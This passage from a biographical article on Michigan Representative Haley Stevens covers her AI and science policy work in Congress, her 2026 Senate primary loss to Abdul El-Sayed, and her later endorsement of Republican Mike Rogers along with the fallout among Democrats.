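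Sue Ellspermann, the president of Ivy Tech, Indiana's community college system, made the most concrete request to Congress. She asked it to let states spend some of their unemployment insurance funds on retraining workers before they lost their jobs. Indiana's fund had a $900 million surplus. None of Stevens's main science bills included the idea, which would have fallen largely to other committees.

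### The House AI Task Force

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties set up a task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans from the House to study AI policy. Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024), from the Office of Valerie Foushee, announced Stevens and two other Democrats from the House Science Committee as members. In it, Stevens said that Michigan had "so much to gain" from AI, particularly in autonomous vehicles and scientific research, and that she would work to "minimize the downsides".

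The task force delivered its report that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It called for writing into law the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computing power and data, and for strengthening the science of testing AI systems. It also recommended investing in AI education in schools and had a chapter on when federal law should override state law. Obernolte gave this summary at a January 2026 hearing, and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) reproduces it.

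Stevens's own part in the report is harder to identify. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) lists her as a member but does not assign her a chapter or recommendation. Her later statement that the group "took a hard look at the state of AI" describes only the group's work. The recommendations led to legislation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for each of two bills, Obernolte's on the research resource and another to make NIST's AI testing center permanent.

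### China and research funding

The subcommittee's first major AI hearing of 2025, on April 8, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January model was close to the best American ones. In her opening statement, *DeepSeek* (2025), Stevens said the release did not show that China had surpassed the United States in AI, but added "yet." She put China only months behind and attributed its progress to lessons from American developers, training on the output of American models, a strong supply of science graduates and an open approach to sharing AI systems.

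She wanted the witnesses to address how to test open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the risks of China leading in them. NIST's AI center addressed testing in a report on DeepSeek that fall. Obernolte later praised the report for assessing the national security implications.

But much of her statement was about the Trump administration. She called a rumored two-thirds cut to NSF a sign that "we are packing it up and going home", and criticized the firing of experts at research agencies. She also argued that new tariffs would make it more expensive to build data centers in the United States. Her most consistent argument about AI has been that the country will fall behind China if it stops paying for research and for the factories that use it.

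She made the same case to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, on January 14, 2026. In *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (2026), she said the president's budget for fiscal year 2026 would cut NIST's funding by $325 million, eliminate more than 500 jobs in its laboratories, hold back its AI work, and weaken cybersecurity and privacy standards. The written statement also describes her as "a former NIST employee", a phrase she did not use when she spoke. American University's timeline of her career lists no job at NIST. She had worked for the Economic Development Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

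Kratsios defended the budget in reply to Babin, saying the administration had proposed consistent funding for AI research even while trying to "right size" federal spending. A budget can protect money labeled for AI and still cut the laboratories and staff whose work supports it.

Stevens questioned Kratsios about the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that helps small and midsize manufacturers adopt new technology. The administration had repeatedly tried to end it. Stevens recalled relying on the program during the auto rescue and asked Kratsios to commit to making it central to a new national manufacturing strategy. He did not commit, replying that the Commerce Department ran the program and that he would like to learn more.

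In response to the case for cutting the program, Stevens said that each dollar spent on it produces $18 in economic output and that its Michigan center created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024. She did not explain how either figure was calculated. As with the auto rescue, the number of jobs "created or saved" depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the program.

### Jobs and the limits of voluntary standards

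By the time she delivered *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on Robotics* (2026) on April 21, Stevens had changed how she talked about jobs. In 2019 she had predicted that AI would mostly transform jobs. Now she said that Congress must "ensure that these technologies enhance rather than replace jobs" and that workers needed a say. Her model was the United Auto Workers, which had negotiated over robots in car plants for decades. She also warned that China controlled much of the supply chain for robots and that the United States did not have "a single advanced robotics foundry". In the statement, she did not propose a law to protect jobs or say what should happen when a company found it cheaper to replace workers.

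Most of what Stevens has sponsored or defended relies on research money, technical help and voluntary standards, partly because the agencies the committee oversees mostly do research and publish guidance. NIST describes its AI guidelines as voluntary. Supporters of this approach in both parties argue that good standards help companies build reliable products and give regulators a common set of tests. Kratsios agreed with Stevens on this point at the January hearing, saying standards were what NIST was "really good at".

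The objection is that voluntary guidance cannot stop a company that ignores it. Lofgren made a version of this argument at the same hearing, after the chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of people without their consent. She criticized the administration, not Stevens, and said that Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens while it passed nothing itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* raised a related concern, arguing that lawmakers had to give NIST's AI center "sufficient resources and authority".

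Stevens clearly supports funding NIST. Obernolte has been more specific about funding for the center itself, which he thinks needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 he offered an amendment to authorize that amount, then withdrew it. Stevens has said less about authority, and in her statements at the DeepSeek, Kratsios and robotics hearings she did not say whether any AI standards should be mandatory.

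Stevens also did not take a side on state AI laws in her opening statement or questions at the Kratsios hearing, although the subject took up much of it. The month before, President Trump had signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Kratsios argued that 50 sets of rules would favor the largest companies, and Obernolte wanted Congress to define which matters to leave to the states.

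Stevens also did not address catastrophic risk in those three hearing statements. She spoke of testing AI for risks and of "trustworthy" AI, but not of people losing control of advanced systems or using them to cause mass casualties. Another Democrat on the committee, George Whitesides of California, came closer to the subject in June 2026 with a successful amendment to the AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill to make NIST's center permanent. His amendment would have the center track AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, which many researchers worry could outpace human oversight. Stevens, then weeks away from her Senate primary, was not among the bill's original sponsors, and the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists no amendment from her to any of the ten.

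## The 2026 Senate campaign and the break with her party

Stevens won three more House elections before she ran for the Senate.

| Election | Opponent | Stevens | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 general | Eric Esshaki (Republican) | 50.2% | 47.8% |
| 2022 primary | Andy Levin | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 2022 general | Mark Ambrose (Republican) | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 2024 primary | Ahmed Ghanim | 87.1% | 12.9% |
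| 2024 general | Nick Somberg (Republican) | 58.2% | 39.6% |

Stevens's closest race was in 2020, when she had no primary opponent but beat Esshaki by only 10,723 votes. A group allied with House Republicans had spent early on ads. Michigan then lost a House seat after the 2020 census, and new boundaries made the 11th district safely Democratic. Her large wins in 2022 and 2024 are therefore weaker evidence of her appeal to swing voters than her narrow wins in 2018 and 2020.

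### The 2022 primary against Andy Levin

The new boundaries also led two Democratic incumbents, Stevens and Levin, to run against each other in the 11th district. Levin's home was now in the 11th, although most of his old district had become part of the new 10th. Most of Stevens's constituents were still in the 11th, but her home in Rochester Hills was now outside it, so she moved to Waterford, within the district.

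Stevens reportedly outspent Levin five to one. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, spent $4.3 million against Levin, who is Jewish. Donors affiliated with EMILYs List provided another $5 million to support Stevens. She campaigned on manufacturing and abortion rights, weeks after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

AIPAC called her victory proof that "being pro-Israel is both good policy and good politics". But its ads had not mentioned its reason for supporting her, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about Israel. Stevens also had an advantage because she had already represented much of the district. She won by 23,391 votes, and no one has separated the effect of the spending from that of other factors.

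### Her case for the Senate seat

Roll Call (2025) reported in January that Stevens was leading the New Democrat Coalition Action Fund, the political fund of a group of 110 mostly moderate House Democrats. Ten of the 13 House Democrats in districts that Trump had just won belonged to the coalition. Stevens told reporters that the coalition was how the party would "get back into the governing chair".

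She made a similar argument for herself that April, when she entered the race to succeed the retiring Gary Peters. She said she could win a general election and had helped Michigan manufacturing, citing the auto rescue and the CHIPS and Science Act. She also opposed Trump's frequently changing tariffs, which she said threatened Michigan jobs. In December 2025, she filed articles of impeachment against Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, saying he had "turned his back on science".

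Party leaders largely agreed that she was the safer choice. Several news organizations reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Kirsten Gillibrand backed her. Senate Democrats' campaign arm did too, according to CBS News' *Democrat Haley Stevens appears with Michigan GOP Senate candidate Mike Rogers* (2026). Stevens had defended Schumer and called him "a great leader" in March 2025, when many Democrats were angry with him for supporting a Republican funding bill. Peters, Governor Gretchen Whitmer and Representative Jim Clyburn of South Carolina also supported her.

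In May 2026, 13 Democratic members of Congress who had won swing districts endorsed Stevens as the best candidate to take on Mike Rogers, the likely Republican nominee, according to her campaign's *Battleground Democrats Who Know How To Win Tough Races Endorse Haley Stevens* (2026). Their experience of close races gave the endorsement some weight, but Stevens had never run statewide, and her last close general election had been six years earlier.

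### The case against her

Abdul El-Sayed, a former Michigan public health official, ran to Stevens's left. The United Auto Workers endorsed him, which undercut her main argument. She had built her career on the auto rescue and, at an April hearing on robotics, had cited the union as a model for protecting workers.

The two candidates disagreed most sharply over Israel. Stevens called herself a "proud pro-Israel Democrat". In July 2026, about two weeks before the primary, she voted against an amendment to end $3.3 billion in annual US military aid to Israel. But she said little about AIPAC. When a reporter asked in May what it meant to accept contributions from the group's donors, she described her campaign as "a love letter to our state" and listed her endorsements.

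Her fundraising also left her vulnerable against an opponent running as an outsider. Stevens supports campaign finance reform and has sponsored a constitutional amendment to let Congress and the states limit political donations. But she did not pledge to refuse money from corporate political action committees, and received $1.7 million from them between 2018 and 2025. It isn't contradictory to support changing the rules while raising money under the existing ones.

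### The outside money

Groups legally independent of Stevens's campaign spent about $62 million to help her in the primary, roughly nine times what similar groups spent for El-Sayed. About half, $31.9 million, came from the United Democracy Project, AIPAC's main super PAC. As of primary day, no other group had spent as much in a federal Democratic primary that year. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate ads with them.

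As in 2022, AIPAC's ads for Stevens did not mention Israel. They promoted her manufacturing work and featured Barack Obama.

Another super PAC, A Stronger Michigan, spent $17 million. It registered with the Federal Election Commission only in June, and *Mother Jones* linked it to Jeff Murray, a corporate lobbyist. Nearly all the donations it had disclosed by the end of July came from Center Forward, a nonprofit that backs moderates in both parties. The disclosures did not include the people or companies behind that money.

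### The August 4 result

El-Sayed won narrowly. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, had withdrawn, but more than 61,000 people still voted for her.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed | 744,952 | 48.4% |
| Haley Stevens | 731,160 | 47.6% |
| Mallory McMorrow (withdrawn) | 61,516 | 4.0% |

Stevens lost by 13,792 votes, or 0.9 percentage points. McMorrow received more than four times that many votes, so her voters could in theory have changed the outcome. If all of them had chosen one of the other two candidates, Stevens would have needed just over 61 percent of them to win. The totals do not show whom they would have preferred or whether they would have voted at all.

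The result also doesn't show whether the outside spending helped or hurt Stevens, because a race this close has many possible explanations. The spending came to about $85 for each vote she received. She might have lost by more without it, but it may have put off some Democrats, particularly those who opposed AIPAC.

### From "full support" to endorsing Rogers

The day after the primary, Stevens said she had called El-Sayed to offer her "full support as we work to defeat Mike Rogers this November". A week later she said "the voters voted, we've got to move on", and that Rogers would "rubber-stamp Donald Trump's chaotic agenda". But she and El-Sayed did not campaign together that fall, and Stevens said he never invited her.

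In late October, Stevens and El-Sayed argued publicly over an ad from an outside group. Solender described the ad as partly blaming US aid to Israel for rising prices. Stevens said it claimed that "Jews are responsible for America's economic woes", and urged El-Sayed to denounce it more forcefully. He responded that she "seems intent on relitigating a primary that ended three months ago". On October 28 her fiancé, Jason Turkish, announced his support for Rogers. Stevens later said Turkish had not influenced her own decision.

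Stevens was due to appear with El-Sayed and Clyburn at a Detroit church on Sunday, November 1, two days before the election. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan representative who had helped organize the event, asked her not to come. Dingell told the Associated Press that the dispute had become "way too distracting" and that the bishop was getting upset (Gibbons, 2026, *Haley Stevens endorses Mike Rogers, bucking Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan Senate race*).

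That Sunday, hours after telling colleagues she would continue to support El-Sayed, Stevens went with Rogers to a different Detroit church, Perfecting Church. On her way in, she said she favored investing in Black-owned businesses, "and that's the policy Mike's going to take on" (Gibbons, 2026, *Haley Stevens joins Mike Rogers in Detroit, bucking Abdul El-Sayed*). She then released a video endorsing Rogers and held a press conference with him. His campaign said it had no advance notice of the endorsement.

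### Her reasons and El-Sayed's answer

Stevens gave a personal reason first. "Abdul made very clear that I was not welcome in his campaign," she told reporters. In the video she added, "And he's right, and that's why I am endorsing Mike Rogers" (Silverman, 2026, *Haley Stevens endorses Mike Rogers as El-Sayed rift deepens*). Her second reason was the dispute over Israel and antisemitism. "We have to stand with country. We can't stand with hate," she said.

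Events partly support her first reason. She and El-Sayed had not campaigned together, and he told reporters that Sunday that he didn't think about her much. But Dingell took responsibility for keeping Stevens away from the joint event, which Stevens had agreed to skip.

El-Sayed disputed Stevens's second reason, saying that anyone who wanted to stand up to hate would probably not support Rogers, Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Stevens had argued in August that Rogers would rubber-stamp Trump's agenda, and neither of her reasons answered that argument. She said she was "still very much a Democrat" and would vote for Democrats for governor and other offices.

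### How the parties reacted

Democrats were angry partly because the seat was important to their chances of winning the Senate. Republicans held a 53–47 majority. Silverman explained that the Democrats' simplest route to control was to keep all 13 of their seats on the ballot, including Michigan's, and win four more.

Schumer, who had backed Stevens in the primary, called her endorsement a "despicable betrayal", according to CBS News' *Chuck Schumer calls Haley Stevens' endorsement of Mike Rogers against Abdul El-Sayed* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said she had "made a terrible decision, blindsided everyone and isolated herself" from the caucus. Curtis Hertel, the Michigan Democratic Party chair, said the endorsement showed she had "abandoned everything she claims to care about".

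Republicans praised her for the same decision. Rogers called it "courage in politics" and said he was glad he wasn't running against her. Trump credited her with "great and almost unprecedented loyalty" to the people of Michigan. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Ronna McDaniel, a former chair of the national and Michigan Republican parties, also praised her.

El-Sayed won on November 3 and became the first Muslim elected to the US Senate. Rogers lost despite the endorsement, which may have moved some votes in either direction. El-Sayed's victory showed that Democrats did not need a moderate to hold the seat, though Stevens may still have been right that she could win it.

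### Staff, party membership and the caucus

Stevens's congressional chief of staff, Justin German, resigned the same day, said that "many" colleagues had also resigned, and urged people to vote for El-Sayed. Her communications director also left, and the Detroit Free Press reported that more than half of her staff had quit. Her office was locked and dark when Congress returned after the election.

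Hertel announced that Stevens no longer belonged to the state party and that it would not take her back, according to Gibbons. Party officials said she had not renewed her membership. The Washington Post reported that this amounted to expulsion, though strictly the party refused her a new membership rather than ending a current one. By that night it had also removed her photo from the list of elected officials on its website.

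The decision did not change her status in Washington, where House Democrats run their own caucus. Lateefah Simon of California, Marc Veasey of Texas and Emily Randall of Washington told Solender they supported removing her from the caucus. Another Democrat said colleagues were citing a rule against endorsing opponents of Democratic candidates. Members also removed her from several group text chats.

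Others were angry with Stevens but doubted it was worth expelling her. One senior Democrat wanted to wait until after the election. Another pointed out that the caucus might still need her vote in her last two months, and several said the question would probably be moot if El-Sayed won, since Stevens was leaving Congress.

Jeffries said that the caucus would discuss "appropriate next steps" when the House returned on November 9. Pelosi publicly opposed expulsion around the same time. Stevens was still a member later that month, and the House Clerk continued to list her as a Democrat. But for the first votes after the election she used the Republican cloakroom, a room off the House floor where reporters and the public could not see her.

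Expulsion would have put her committee seats at risk, because members receive them through their party. *Kiley loses committee assignments after switching parties* (Hill, 2026) reports that Kevin Kiley of California lost his seats on three committees in March after he gave notice that he was leaving the Republican Party to serve as an independent. He needed a Republican committee's approval to get them back, even though he planned to keep working with the party. Stevens remained in her party's House caucus, so she probably kept her committee seats.

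### The December permitting bill

On December 1, the House took up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, one of the largest bills of Stevens's final weeks in office. The act changes how the federal government reviews energy, transmission, housing and infrastructure projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September, and the Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House approved it 249–176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026). It became law on December 3.

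The bill also addresses the cost of powering data centers, which run AI and other online services. A new data center can require power lines and other grid upgrades, and utilities may spread the cost across all their customers. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the bill would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the upgrades they need. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately.

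The office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write the bill, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The figures come from a consultancy's report and a sponsor of the bill, so they are better read as a projection than as a guaranteed saving.

The House had already passed a weaker measure in September by 417 to 3. It would require state regulators only to consider whether data centers and other large users should pay such costs (Groom and McCaskill, 2026, *US House advances first bill addressing economic impact of data center boom*).

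The December bill was much more divisive because it also sped up approvals for renewable and fossil fuel projects. Labor unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026). One critic was Will Lawrence, a Democrat who had just won a Lansing-area House seat after campaigning against data centers. He acknowledged that the bill had good provisions but argued that it would help wealthy corporations "run roughshod over local communities", as quoted in Johnson's *Incoming Congressman* (2026).

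Stevens belonged to two groups of Democrats that mostly voted in opposite ways on the bill. She was a member of the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group that endorsed the bill on the day of the vote. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) said the bill reflected more than 95 percent of the recommendations in its own permitting plan. Dunham (2026), in *The BAAJA Democrats*, counted 17 of the caucus's 23 Democrats in favor but found that Democrats from safe seats, like hers, mostly voted no. These totals do not show how Stevens voted.
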